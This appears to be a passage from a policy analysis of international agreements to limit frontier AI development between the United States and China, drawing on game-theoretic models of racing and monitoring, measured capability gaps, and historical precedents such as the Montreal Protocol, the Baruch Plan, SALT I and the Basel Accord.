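A prisoner's dilemma rules out cooperation only if the states choose once. Suppose the figures for D = 100 apply every year. A state that secretly races gains 2 in the first year, but if the other state finds out and races too, both lose 10 in the next. Cheating then leaves a state worse off unless its government values next year's payoff less than a fifth as much as this year's. The threat to race in response is believable because a state whose rival is racing does better by racing than by holding back.

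States in a prisoner's dilemma can therefore negotiate an agreement if each can detect a breach and respond in time, which is why detection is a separate condition. The threat of retaliation does not deter a state that can race in secret for years or win permanently before the other side responds.

In an assurance game, a state gains nothing by breaking the agreement, even if nobody notices, so the parties need confidence in each other more than they need penalties. How much confidence they need depends on D. With D at 200, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a 50 percent chance that the other will. That threshold falls to about 8 percent when D is 400 and rises to about 95 percent when D is 130. Governments near the lower boundary would probably want inspections almost as thorough as in a prisoner's dilemma. At higher values of D, they might be satisfied with public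 statements, visits and small reciprocal steps.

### A race in which each side watches the other

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, by the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026), models two AI firms that can change speed at any moment. Each firm picks a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing), and its capability is the sum of its past speeds. A safety threshold, representing progress in safety research and institutions, rises at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1.

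There is no danger while the more capable firm stays at or below the threshold. Above it, a disaster can happen at any moment and would end both firms' profits forever. The danger may increase with the distance above the threshold, and it continues during a pause until safety catches up. Before any disaster, a firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at a smaller rate β with its rival's. "Pacing" firms move along the threshold together at speed *g*.

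Fudenberg and Koh summarize the danger of racing in one number, the effective hazard. This is the constant rate of disaster that would make racing from the threshold worth as much as it is under the actual risk. They then look for equilibria, which are pairs of strategies that neither firm would gain by abandoning alone, and find three regions:

- **Low risk: an effective hazard below (1 − *g*)(α − β).** Racing is an equilibrium and permanent pacing is not. Joint racing makes both firms' profits grow faster than joint pacing does, and the risk is too small to cancel the gain.
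- **Intermediate risk: between that level and (1 − *g*)α.** Racing and pacing are both equilibria. Both firms would prefer to pace, but neither can bring that about simply by slowing down.
- **High risk: above (1 − *g*)α.** Pacing is an equilibrium and permanent racing is not, because a firm would gain by slowing for a while even if its rival kept racing.

For example, with α = 2, β = 1 and *g* = ½, the boundaries are 0.5 and 1. At a hazard of 0.9 and a discount rate of 3, two tied firms at the threshold would each get 0.4 per unit of current profit from pacing and 0.345 from racing. In a case Fudenberg and Koh consider with these values, a firm with a small lead gets 0.340 if it slows while its rival races on. This is slightly less than it would get by racing, so it keeps racing, although both firms would be better off pacing.

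The low-risk region resembles deadlock, and the intermediate region resembles an assurance game. No region corresponds to a prisoner's dilemma, because each firm sees its rival speed up and can respond at once. Fudenberg and Koh prove that, as long as the hazard never exceeds (1 − *g*)α, firms that start level at the threshold can sustain permanent pacing exactly when both prefer it to racing. The agreement holds because any departure from it sets off a permanent race.

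Firms are tempted to race again when they can hide their progress. In another version of the model, a firm's new capability becomes visible to its rival only when the firm deploys it, after a lag. A firm that secretly races during the lag builds a lead that its rival cannot erase by racing later. At high risk, pacing can survive any lag, but at intermediate risk it survives only if the lag is short enough. With the values above and a constant hazard of 0.9, the longest tolerable lag is about 0.61 units of time, compared with only about 0.09 at a hazard of 0.6. The units don't correspond to months, but the comparison suggests that the less the parties fear disaster, the faster they have to detect a breach.

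Fudenberg and Koh suggest that placing outside evaluators in the companies could shorten the lag. They also find that faster progress on safety makes pacing easier to sustain, because a firm then gives up less growth by keeping to the threshold.

The result concerns two profit-maximizing firms. The paper suggests in a footnote that it might also apply to the United States and China, but does not model governments. A government that counted its citizens' deaths as well as lost profits would have more reason to hold back, as the paper notes about firms that take social losses into account. But a government may also want a lead for military reasons, which the paper's profit formula does not include. The starting point matters even in the favorable regions, because a leader already far above the safety threshold may keep racing forever.

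### The Montreal Protocol

The successful 1987 agreement to protect the ozone layer is a case of converging national interests. Manufacturers used chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, in spray cans, refrigerators and foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland suggested that these gases would drift into the upper atmosphere and destroy the ozone that blocks harmful ultraviolet light. Formal talks on limiting CFCs began in December 1986. The United States wanted to cut them by 95 percent, while the European Community wanted only a freeze.

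European governments were protecting their producers. In *The Case of the Montreal Protocol* (2005), Benedick, the chief American negotiator, recalled finding an official European instruction on the letterhead of Atochem, a French chemical company. The American government was divided. Interior Secretary Donald Hodel led a group of officials who questioned the science and opposed deep cuts, according to the National Security Archive's *Ronald Reagan Climate Hero* (2024).

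In May 1987 President Reagan's Council of Economic Advisers, which had been skeptical of regulation, estimated that a freeze followed by a 20 percent cut would prevent about 992,900 American deaths. It put the benefits at roughly 100 times the costs and thought a further 30 percent cut would also be worthwhile. Reagan overruled Hodel's group in June. The National Security Archive thinks the estimate and pressure from Secretary of State George Shultz must have mattered, but how Reagan reached his decision remains unclear.

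The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) did its own analysis. Sunstein (2008), in *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, reproduces its estimates for the United States, in 1985 dollars:

| | Benefits | Costs |
|---|---|---|
| The United States makes the cuts alone | $1,373 billion | $21 billion |
| Other countries join the protocol | $3,575 billion | $21 billion |

By these figures, the United States was like a state with D at 600. The benefits it gained from cutting CFCs exceeded its costs whatever other countries did, and their participation made those benefits about two and a half times as large.

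American companies' interests changed too. Sunstein notes that their position began to shift in 1986, apparently because they were making progress on safe substitutes. Without a treaty, they also risked a disadvantage abroad, because the State Department expected courts to force the EPA to impose cuts on American firms alone. A firm that disliked regulation could therefore still prefer a treaty that covered its foreign competitors.

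The change was gradual. DuPont, the world's largest producer, told Congress in 1987 that the science was not yet conclusive, according to the Centre for Public Impact's *The Montreal Protocol*. The company did not promise to stop making CFCs until March 1988, the same month an international panel reported ozone losses over the northern hemisphere. The companies said they had merely followed the science, while diplomats credited a new environmental awareness. Maxwell (1997) considers both explanations too simple and points to the role of DuPont and other large producers.

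The final text required industrial countries to halve their CFC consumption by 1998. It also restricted trade with countries that stayed out. Members had to ban imports of the controlled chemicals from non-members within a year of the protocol's entry into force. They were later to ban imports of products containing the chemicals, and they agreed to consider a ban on products made with them. These rules discouraged producers from moving to a country outside the agreement. Scott Barrett has analyzed how such penalties affect membership.

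Poorer countries used few CFCs but expected to use more. An Indian diplomat told Benedick early on, "Rich man's problem – rich man's solution." The protocol let these countries increase their use up to a set level for ten years, then gave them another ten to halve it. In 1990 the members added a fund, initially of $240 million, to help poorer countries pay for the change. The Foreign Service Journal (2010) describes the fund and the longer deadlines as essential to overcoming the reluctance of countries such as China and India. The countries that most wanted restraint paid others to accept it, as state B does in the example.

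Sunstein contrasts the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting substances with the 1997 Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases. Prominent estimates gave the United States high costs and low benefits from Kyoto, and the Senate unanimously opposed such terms. That the United States led the Montreal Protocol but rejected Kyoto supports the idea that estimated payoffs matter. But Daniel Magraw, in a reply to Sunstein, doubts that cost-benefit analysis is reliable and thinks other considerations may drive governments' decisions.

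### Where the likeness to AI fails

CFCs were useful, but no country expected to dominate another by making more of them. A lone racer gains 10 units in the example, but with CFCs that gain was close to zero. Companies could also replace CFCs with other chemicals and keep selling refrigerators. A government that limits frontier AI gives up some of the capability it wants, and there may be no safer substitute that gives the same advantage.

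The United States could also protect many of its own citizens by acting alone, since it accounted for nearly half of global CFC use. With AI, a pause by either the United States or China would not remove the danger from the other country's models. The United States also pushed hardest for limits on CFCs, but it opposes limits on AI, where it has the leading developers.

Ozone and AI differ less in scientific uncertainty than one might expect. When governments signed the Montreal Protocol, thirty years of measurements had shown no statistically meaningful ozone loss over the middle latitudes, according to Benedick. Most scientists considered the hole over Antarctica an anomaly. Governments acted on estimates and later tightened the rules, expanding the list of controlled chemicals from 8 to more than 90. But economists could estimate how many cancers ozone loss would cause, and no comparable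 estimate for an AI disaster is generally accepted. Ozone also declined slowly enough for governments to correct a weak first agreement, and they may not have that much time with AI.

### Who gets what

Fearon (1998) objects in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* that a shared interest in cooperating does not settle the terms. Two states might both prefer any ceiling on training runs to an unlimited race, yet disagree on how high it should be. Fearon argues that states have to bargain over which agreement to adopt before they can enforce it, and that simple games like the one above omit this stage.

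In his model, two states would both gain from either of two deals, but each prefers a different one. Each waits for the other to give in, and both lose out until one does. If neither deal could be enforced, the states have no reason to bargain seriously. But when both deals are enforceable, the longer an agreement would last, the more reason each state has to hold out for its preferred terms, because it would benefit from them for longer.

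In one of Fearon's examples, a state's preferred deal is worth 1 a year, the other deal is worth 0 and having no agreement is worth -5. If governments discount future gains by 10 percent a year, the average wait for an agreement is about one year in the least efficient equilibrium. His formula gives two years at a discount rate of 5 percent and five years at 2 percent. Concern for the future therefore makes governments keep an agreement once they have it, but it can also make them slower to reach one.

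Fearon thinks this explains the early Cold War better than a simple prisoner's dilemma does. Eisenhower's secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, wrote in 1955 that the Soviet economy could not match American military output indefinitely. He called America's greater potential a bargaining power "which should not be cheaply relinquished." A government that expects its lead in AI to grow has the same reason to wait, and so does one that is behind but expects to catch up.

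Fearon points out that his model allows only two deals, while real negotiators can usually offer something in between. Standard models with continuous offers predict immediate agreement when both sides know each other's limits, but when they don't, the theory allows either quick agreement or long delay. An obvious compromise can also help negotiators agree. The Montreal negotiators settled within nine months on a 50 percent cut, between a freeze and a 95 percent cut.

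Enforcement may also be a larger obstacle than the record of negotiations suggests. Fearon grants that governments tend to bargain seriously only when they expect to enforce the result, so studies of actual negotiations miss cases in which governments never tried to negotiate. Drezner (2000) tests the argument on economic sanctions that several states impose together, and concludes that they fail mainly because states and private traders violate them, rather than because of bargaining problems.

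The terms of an agreement can reduce the incentive to hold out. Fearon expects states to settle faster when the benefits will last only a short time. An AI agreement that expired after two years would leave less to fight over than a permanent one, but it would also give cheaters less to lose. Fear of disaster also reduces the incentive to hold out, because it makes waiting more harmful. If the annual loss from having no agreement in Fearon's example rose from 5 to 10, the average wait at a 10 percent discount rate would fall from one year to six months.

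### Relative gains

A government may reject a deal that benefits it because the deal would also benefit its rival. Suppose an agreement creates 10 units of benefit for two states to divide, and each unit one state receives later forces the other to spend half a unit guarding against a stronger rival. An equal division leaves each with 5 − 2.5, or 2.5. A division of 8 to 2 leaves the state with the smaller share with 2 − 4, or −2, so it will refuse. If each unit instead forced the other state to spend two units, even an equal division would leave each with 5 − 10, or −5, and no division would benefit both.

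Fearon reserves the term "relative-gains problem" for this last situation, in which at least one state rejects every possible division because it fears later coercion and the stronger state cannot credibly promise not to use its new power. A state that merely wants a larger share is engaged in ordinary bargaining. Fearon finds little evidence that fear of coercion was the main reason for hard bargaining in the trade disputes others had cited as examples.

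The fear that cooperation will strengthen a rival is more plausible for AI because the same model may help a company write software and an army find targets. But how plausible it is depends on what the parties exchange. Sharing advanced chips or model designs would add much more to a rival's capabilities than exchanging warnings about accidents.

### What the two governments' conduct suggests

Neither the American nor the Chinese government has ordered its developers to slow down regardless of what the other does. So, at least on training limits, neither behaves like a state with D above 500. Their conduct could fit a prisoner's dilemma, deadlock, or an assurance game in which neither trusts the other, because both sides race in all three.

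Fearon suggests a way to tell deadlock from a fear of cheating. Leaders who believe that only the fear of cheating keeps them from a valuable agreement should be unhappy about not having one and look for better ways to monitor each other. President Trump instead opposes any outside limit, which looks more like deadlock, though he could be holding out for better terms. President Xi's calls for coordination are also hard to interpret, because a country that is behind in AI gives up little by making them.

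A public offer to accept a specific limit and inspections if the other side did the same would be much better evidence. A government that preferred racing would risk having the offer accepted. Neither government has made such an offer.

Some American developers have called for more restraint than their government has. Fudenberg and Koh report that in September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for slowing AI development so that safety work could catch up, and that the heads of several rival firms supported him. Critics replied that government intervention could mainly protect established companies' profits. The history of CFCs suggests that a treaty can work even when companies want both to prevent harm and to protect their profits, but American CFC producers had substitutes to sell and expected regulation at home if the talks failed.

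Interests converge more clearly on narrower subjects. Neither government gains when criminals obtain a model that can attack hospitals or power grids, and keeping such a model from them would not put either government behind in the AI race.

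## Measuring the gap between leader and follower

A limit on training could change which country leads in AI, so each government has to consider its own position. The leader fears giving up an advantage it could have extended. Scher and colleagues list this among the drawbacks of their own proposal, which they say "cedes the U.S. technological lead in AI". The follower fears that a treaty freezing training would keep it in second place.

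A narrow gap can make the leader less willing to slow down. When the Beijing startup Moonshot AI released its Kimi K3 model in July 2026, Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) described alarm in Silicon Valley and Washington. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, argued that the United States could not afford to slow development with excessive regulation, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. A wide gap gives the leader more time to be careful, but also less reason to bargain. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) takes the gap to be about seven months and thinks governments' incentives may depend sensitively on its size.

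### How far behind Chinese models are

Researchers usually express the gap as a lag, meaning how long ago the leader's best model was as good as the follower's best model is now. In April 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body in the US Commerce Department, measured the lag by testing the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks, or sets of test tasks, in cybersecurity, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. Using a statistical method from school examinations, it gave each model an ability score and each task a difficulty score, chosen to best fit the record of successes and failures. CAISI (2026) found V4 about as capable as OpenAI's GPT-5, which was then eight months old.

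DeepSeek's own results put V4 level with American models that were only two months old. They differ from CAISI's results largely because of the choice of tests. On one public mathematics test, V4 scored 97 percent and GPT-5.5, the strongest American model in the comparison, scored 100. On a software test that CAISI had kept private, V4 scored 44 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 78. A developer can train on public tests, deliberately or by accident. CAISI fixed its list of tests in advance, so it could not pick the ones on which V4 did badly.

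A second Chinese model was closer to the frontier. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) rated GLM-5.2, released in June, as similar overall to an American model from December 2025 and, in cybersecurity, to one from February 2026. NDTV reported that Britain's AI Security Institute estimated the leading Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were four to seven months behind closed frontier models, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. The British tests covered finding security flaws, analysing encryption and carrying out longer cyberattacks, according to Dagens PS's *Kinas AI-utvecklare knappar in*.

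| Estimate | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's own tests, April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and American models | About 2 months |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and the American frontier, five subjects | About 8 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and American models, overall | About 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and American models, cybersecurity | About 4 months |
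| UK AI Security Institute, July 2026 | Chinese open-weight models and closed frontier models, cybersecurity | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | Chinese models and the American frontier since 2023 | 7 months on average, from 4 to 14 |

Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index, and its average covers more than three years, so it reflects the present gap less well than the other estimates do. The most recent figure is from *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, in which Ahmed (2026) wrote in late November that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind. He cited export controls and a crackdown on distillation (training a model on a stronger model's output).

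### Why the estimates differ

Part of the spread comes from when analysts measure the lag. Suppose a Chinese developer releases a model every four months, and each one matches an American model from six months earlier. The lag is six months on the day of a release and almost ten months just before the next one. An analyst who measures only on release days will report six months, while one who averages over the year will report eight.

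The measured gap also depends on which models are compared. Epoch AI found that open-weight models had trailed closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. An open-weight model can come from outside China, and a Chinese company may keep its best model closed, so this figure does not measure the gap between China and the United States, although journalists can easily report it that way. CAISI's comparison covers publicly released models, but a government negotiating a limit would also worry about unreleased models in the other side's laboratories.

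Some measures compare performance instead of estimating a lag. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) says that the distance between the top American and Chinese models "has closed almost completely". But the 2.7 percent lead it found in March is a difference in scores, which bunch together when every model does well. GPT-5.5 was 460 points above V4 on CAISI's ability scale, which corresponds to about 14 times the odds of solving a given task.

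Sources disagree even about whether the gap is growing. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* reports that CAISI's chart in May showed the gap widening, while an index by the testing firm Artificial Analysis showed it roughly constant. The Decoder suspects CAISI of a political agenda, which is possible, but a wish to flatter American developers would not explain why CAISI found a smaller lag in July.

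Kimi K3 revived the same argument. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) counts 19 of 35 benchmarks on which Moonshot's published results put it ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Dean Ball, a strategist at OpenAI and former White House adviser, compared its coding to that of the best public models from the first quarter of 2026, according to The Decoder's *Just like Deepseek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs*, which would mean a lag of three and a half to six and a half months. Government testers at the UK AI Security Institute and CAISI found it much weaker at hacking. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that it completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, compared with 28.5 for the best American models.

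Based on this evidence, the lag between leader and follower seems to be four to eight months for publicly released models in mid-2026. That is much shorter than the gap between the United States and the Soviet Union when they first tried to negotiate over nuclear weapons.

### The Baruch Plan, 1946

In 1946 the United States had atomic bombs and the Soviet Union had none. The UN General Assembly had just set up an Atomic Energy Commission of the eleven Security Council members and Canada. To prepare the American position, Under Secretary of State Dean Acheson's committee relied on a group of consultants that included the physicist Robert Oppenheimer. The consultants doubted that inspectors could police atomic plants that governments still owned, so they proposed an international authority that would own the uranium mines and run every plant that could make material for bombs. The authority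 would spread its plants among many countries. A government that wanted bombs would first have to seize the plants on its territory, which would warn other governments.

President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan, and Baruch made it tougher. His version, which he put to the commission on 14 June, called for punishing violators and said that no country could use its Security Council veto to escape punishment.

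The two sides disagreed over whether inspection or disarmament should come first. Baruch proposed that the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock once the system of control was working. The Soviet Union would therefore have had to open its territory and give up its own bomb project while the United States still had bombs. Five days later, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed a treaty that would ban atomic weapons and require the destruction of all stocks within three months of taking effect, with controls to be worked out separately. The United States would then have had to destroy its bombs before it could check what Soviet laboratories were doing.

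Gromyko also refused to give up the veto. The United States and its friends had a secure majority at the UN, so Moscow could expect to lose any vote on punishment. Acheson wrote in his memoirs that Moscow could see Baruch's provision as an attempt to turn the UN into an alliance backing an American threat of war. The provision would probably have achieved little anyway, since seriously punishing a great power means going to war with it, which is difficult under any voting rule.

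In July, during the talks, the United States tested two bombs at Bikini Atoll. Toward the end of the year the Soviet Union made a small concession, accepting that the veto would not apply to the inspectors' daily work. Baruch still pressed for a decision, and on 30 December the commission backed his approach by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The vote did not settle the matter, because the report went to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union could block it. A few days before the vote, Soviet physicists had started their first reactor, in Moscow.

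The talks continued without result, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949. The Central Intelligence Agency had estimated that mid-1953 was the most likely date, and American leaders had bargained as if they had more time than they did.

Historians disagree about whether a better offer could have worked. Some blame Baruch's additions. Barton Bernstein, in *The Quest for Security* (1974), concluded that neither government was willing to take the risks the other demanded. David Holloway, who used Soviet sources for *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), showed that Stalin had ordered an all-out bomb program in August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke. His account makes it doubtful that any American offer would have stopped the program. If so, the veto mattered less than the gap, since Stalin did not want to stay behind and had good reason to think he could catch up.

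### SALT I, 1972

The Soviet Union turned down a freeze again in 1964, when President Johnson proposed one on long-range missiles and bombers. The United States then had several times as many long-range missiles. It stopped adding land-based missiles in 1967, at 1,054, but the Soviet Union kept building and passed the American total around 1970. The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) had opened in Helsinki in November 1969.

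President Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed two agreements in Moscow on 26 May 1972. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited each side to two missile defense sites, with up to 100 interceptors at each. A five-year interim agreement froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles. It left the Soviet Union with about 1,600 land-based launchers and allowed it up to 950 on submarines, compared with 710 for the United States. But the United States had more bombers and roughly twice as many warheads, which the agreement did not limit, so neither side had to accept being behind on every measure.

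Neither side admitted inspectors. Each counted the other's missile silos from satellites and promised not to interfere with the other's satellites.

Raymond Garthoff, a member of the American delegation who later wrote *Détente and Confrontation* (1985), treated acceptance of parity as the basis for the deal. Later historians have complicated that view. John Maurer argues in *Competitive Arms Control* (2022) that Nixon and his adviser Henry Kissinger wanted to cap the Soviet advantage in numbers while the United States pressed its advantage in technology. James Cameron's *The Double Game* (2018) stresses that Congress had turned against missile defense, so Nixon was trading away a system he might not have been able to build. The arms race continued under the agreement, as both sides fitted more warheads to each missile.

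Two cases cannot show that parity made the difference. By 1972 Stalin was also dead, satellites could count missiles, and each side could destroy the other after absorbing a first strike. States can also reach unequal agreements. In the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, Japan accepted three-fifths of the battleship tonnage allowed to the United States or Britain, though it withdrew in the 1930s. Still, the Soviet Union rejected a freeze when it was far behind and accepted one after it had caught up, as one would expect if fear of permanent second place had been an obstacle.

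### The response window

Once two rivals have agreed to stop, each needs time to react if the other secretly continues. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, a preprint published in November, Texas A&M University economist Gan (2026) calculates how much time they would have and what they would give up to protect it. In his main example, a leader and a follower six months behind agree to pause capability research for 36 months while continuing safety research.

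Suppose the leader halts and the follower secretly carries on. The follower advances through its own research and through diffusion, the spread of knowledge from the leader, which closes about 10.6 percent of the remaining gap each month. As the gap shrinks, the follower has less to learn from the leader and must rely more on its own research, so it slows down. It therefore needs 12 months to catch up, twice its lag. If the follower's own research had a constant speed *a*, the gap started at *G* and diffusion closed a share *δ* of what remained each month, the catch-up time would be ln(1 + *δG*/*a*)/*δ*. This is roughly double the lag when diffusion starts out about four times as fast as the follower's own research.

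That 12-month figure applies only if the follower begins to cheat at the start of the pause. Both countries keep adding chips, and their computing power doubles every six months. Gan assumes that quadrupling computing power only doubles the speed of research, so research at a given capability becomes twice as fast each year. A follower that begins to cheat one year into the pause catches up in 8.61 months, and one that begins after two years catches up in 5.74 months.

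The response window is the catch-up time minus the time the leader needs to restart its own program. Gan sets the restart time to zero in the main example, so the window equals the catch-up time. It shrinks from 12 months to less than six over two years, although the visible gap between the two countries does not change.

### What it costs to keep the agreement

Gan gives each country a payoff of 2.5 if both pause and 1 if both race. If one cheats while the other keeps pausing, the cheater gets 3.2 and the other gets 0.6. These payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma. If the leader discovers the breach in time, it resumes development, since 1 is better than 0.6, and both countries get 1.

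A party gains nothing by cheating once the chance of discovery reaches about 32 percent, because it can then expect 0.32 × 1 + 0.68 × 3.2, or about 2.5, which is what it gets from complying. If monitors make *m* discoveries a month on average and the window lasts *w* months, their chance of finding the breach in time is 1 − e^(−*mw*). To reach 32 percent, *mw* has to be at least 0.383, so halving the window doubles the monitoring the parties need.

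Monitoring costs each country 27*m*, where *m* is the number of discoveries a month. A pause is worth 1.5 more than a race to each country, so neither will accept more than 1.5/27, or 0.0556, discoveries a month. At that rate, the window must last at least 0.383/0.0556, or 6.89, months, which is the critical response window. If the window is shorter, enough monitoring to deter cheating would cost more than the agreement is worth.

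The follower's window falls to 6.89 months at month 18.9 of the pause. After that, both countries would refuse to pay for the monitoring they need, though it might still be technically possible. The date depends heavily on the price:

| Monitoring cost | Shortest workable window | Cooperation lasts until |
|---|---|---|
| Half | 3.45 months | Month 31.8 |
| Main example | 6.89 months | Month 18.9 |
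| Double | 13.79 months | It never starts |

At half the cost, the model stops at month 31.8 because a later breach could not succeed before the pause ended. At double the cost, the parties need a window of almost 14 months but have only 12 on the first day. Cooperation also ends sooner if the leader reacts slowly. At the original cost, it ends at month 10.9 if the leader takes two months to restart. Plan A of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, calls for a five-year pause.

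An agreement can also make cooperation last longer. If both countries commit to the same safety research, and can check that commitment, the pause becomes safer and therefore more valuable to each. In Gan's illustration, cooperation then lasts until month 25.5.

### How far to trust the dates

Month 18.9 depends on assumed inputs and is not a forecast. The six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up time come from the AI Futures Project's judgments. Gan assumed the growth of computing power, the monitoring cost and the leader's own 12-month window, which matters if the leader cheats. He acknowledges that no evidence guides the values he puts on survival and control. If the leader's window also shrinks as chips accumulate, and 12 months of full-speed progress is enough for its breach to be decisive, cooperation ends at month 12.4 instead.

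A more serious problem is the model's assumption that a cheater wins a strategic victory by overtaking the paused leader. In Gan's simulation, a follower that cheats from the first day overtakes the leader but still loses the race to the most advanced AI, because the leader restarts on schedule and finishes first at month 39.6. The payoffs make sense only if a temporary lead is very valuable, perhaps because a state can use it against its rival immediately.

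A high estimate of danger can also unexpectedly delay cooperation. In the scenario behind the model, a race from the start of the pause carries an 80 percent chance of catastrophe. The leader would rather keep waiting than restart at that risk, so its threat to respond is not credible until safety research has made a race less dangerous. Cooperation is therefore possible only from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

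Deterrence in this sense still leaves a large risk. At the minimum level of monitoring, a country that cheats has a 68 percent chance of success. Even if both countries spent their entire gain from the agreement on monitoring, a breach on the first day would succeed about half the time. Defense ministries would probably reject those odds. The finding that holds under most changes to the numbers is that the window shrinks during a pause, as long as computing power keeps growing.

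### Why parity can both help and hurt

Near-equal rivals find it harder to agree in Gan's model, although the history of SALT suggests the opposite. In the model, the more computing power a follower has, the less time it needs to catch up, and between equals any secret progress puts the cheater ahead. An agreement between equals can therefore work only if a small lead is not decisive.

| Relationship between the two countries | Window at the start | Cooperation lasts until |
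|---|---|---|
| Six months apart, 81 percent of the follower's initial progress from diffusion | 12.0 months | Month 18.9 |
| Six months apart, 41 percent from diffusion | 7.6 months | Month 2.5 |
| Six months apart, equal computing power, no diffusion | 4.4 months | It never starts |
| Equal, and a six-month lead is decisive | 6.0 months | It never starts |
| Equal, and a 12-month lead is decisive | 12.0 months | Month 12.4 |
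| Equal, and an 18-month lead is decisive | 18.0 months | Month 22.8 |

A follower that has as much computing power as the leader but lags six months behind needs about 2.7 times as much monitoring as the follower in the main example.

The two findings concern different obstacles. The Baruch talks failed before response time mattered, because the Soviet Union would not accept a freeze while it was behind. Gan's main example leaves this obstacle out by assuming that both countries prefer a joint pause to a race and that each would get half of the control over the outcome if they raced. When he relaxes the second assumption, his results move closer to the historical pattern. If the leader would get 55 percent of the control, the follower gains less from the agreement and cooperation ends at month 10.8. At 60 percent, it ends at month 2.9. In the model, too, a lead can hurt an agreement if the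 follower expects the lead to determine who wins.

SALT is an example of parity with a long window. By 1972 each side had enough missiles on submarines to retaliate after any attack, so a few dozen hidden launchers would have changed little. Building enough to matter would have taken years, and satellites could watch the construction sites cheaply. In Gan's terms, a lead had to be long to be decisive, and monitoring was cheap. Two near-equal AI powers could reach an agreement under the same conditions. At half of Gan's monitoring cost, for example, the window only has to last 3.45 months, so even the follower that could catch up in 4.4 months can join a pause.

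A lead in AI may not have to be long to be decisive. If AI systems speed up AI research, a small head start may grow quickly. In Gan's model, for example, a developer at full speed needs about 15 months to cover the first half of the capability scale and only 3 months to cover the second. A lead would matter less if states had good defenses against the other side's models, or if armies and companies took years to put new models to use.

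### Applying the test to the United States and China

Published estimates put the Chinese lag at four to eight months. The response window, however, depends on catch-up time, which nobody has measured. Estimating catch-up time from the lag requires knowing how much of China's progress depends on American work. If nearly all of it does, a six-month lag could mean a window of about a year. If none of it does, the window is about six months, already below Gan's critical value. Scher and colleagues roughly guess that a Chinese company would catch up with a paused United States in around six months, which is close to the second case.

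The evidence here is thin. Western companies have often attributed Chinese progress to distillation, but The Decoder reported that Michiel Bakker, a researcher at MIT and Google DeepMind, thinks distillation alone cannot account for Kimi K3. Gan's follower also does only about as much research of its own as 1.7 percent of the leader's computing power would support. Chinese developers probably do considerably more, in which case 12 months would be too long.

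An analyst judging a proposed pause should estimate the follower's catch-up time on the last day of the pause, when that time is shortest, and subtract the time needed to detect a breach and restart development. If little or nothing is left, the parties would need a shorter pause, cheaper monitoring or a limit on new chips.

In Gan's model, halving the rate of diffusion lengthens the catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9. A successful American crackdown on distillation would therefore give Washington more time to respond to a breach, but it would also leave China further behind and so give Beijing more reason to refuse a freeze.

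## Comparing domestic rules on frontier AI

An international agreement would normally bind AI developers through each country's own law, so a government that already regulates its developers would need less new legislation. Suppose state A requires safety reports on models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, and state B on models trained with more than 10²⁶. An operation is one arithmetic step, and regulators use the total as a rough guide to how capable a model is likely to be. An agreement requiring reports above 10²⁶ operations would need no new law in either state. If the threshold were 10²⁵, B would have to extend its law to models trained with fewer operations. If B had no law, it would need a regulator and a definition of a covered model before it could implement either agreement.

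Similar laws also make an agreement easier to run. Two regulators who count computation and define accidents in the same way can compare their records directly.

Companies regulated at home also have a reason to want their foreign rivals bound by the same rules, as American CFC producers did. *Resolving the regulator's dilemma* (Kapstein 1989) gives an example from banking. Two banks each have $100 in assets, but the first has $5 of capital and the second $2.50. If shareholders demand a 50 percent return on capital, the first bank has to earn $2.50 and the second only $1.25, so the second can charge its customers less. Governments that want their banks to win business therefore have a reason to loosen their rules, which Kapstein calls competitive deregulation.

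### The Basel Accord, 1988

Bank supervisors overcame this problem in the 1980s. The Latin American debt crisis of 1982 had shown how little capital many large banks held. A bank's capital is, roughly, its owners' money, which absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. Supervisors from the main industrial countries, the Group of Ten (G10), had been meeting in Basel, Switzerland, since the mid-1970s, but by early 1984 their talks on capital had stalled.

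In January 1986 American regulators proposed that banks hold more capital against riskier business. The banks objected that foreign competitors without such a rule would have an advantage (Lichtenstein, *Introductory Note to the Basle Committee Paper on Proposals for International Convergence*, 1988). The Federal Reserve, the American central bank, then turned to the Bank of England, which already used a similar method. Its chairman, Paul Volcker, raised the matter over dinner at the home of the Bank of England's governor in September 1986. Four months later the two countries published a joint proposal.

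The Bank of England's *Convergence of capital adequacy in the UK and US* (1987) expressed the hope that other countries, "notably Japan", would follow, and announced that the new minimum would apply to all banks in both countries. A Japanese bank that wanted a subsidiary in London or New York could therefore expect to have to meet the rule there, whatever its own government decided. But the Americans were not ready to go ahead with only one partner and, according to Lichtenstein, put off their final rules until more countries had joined.

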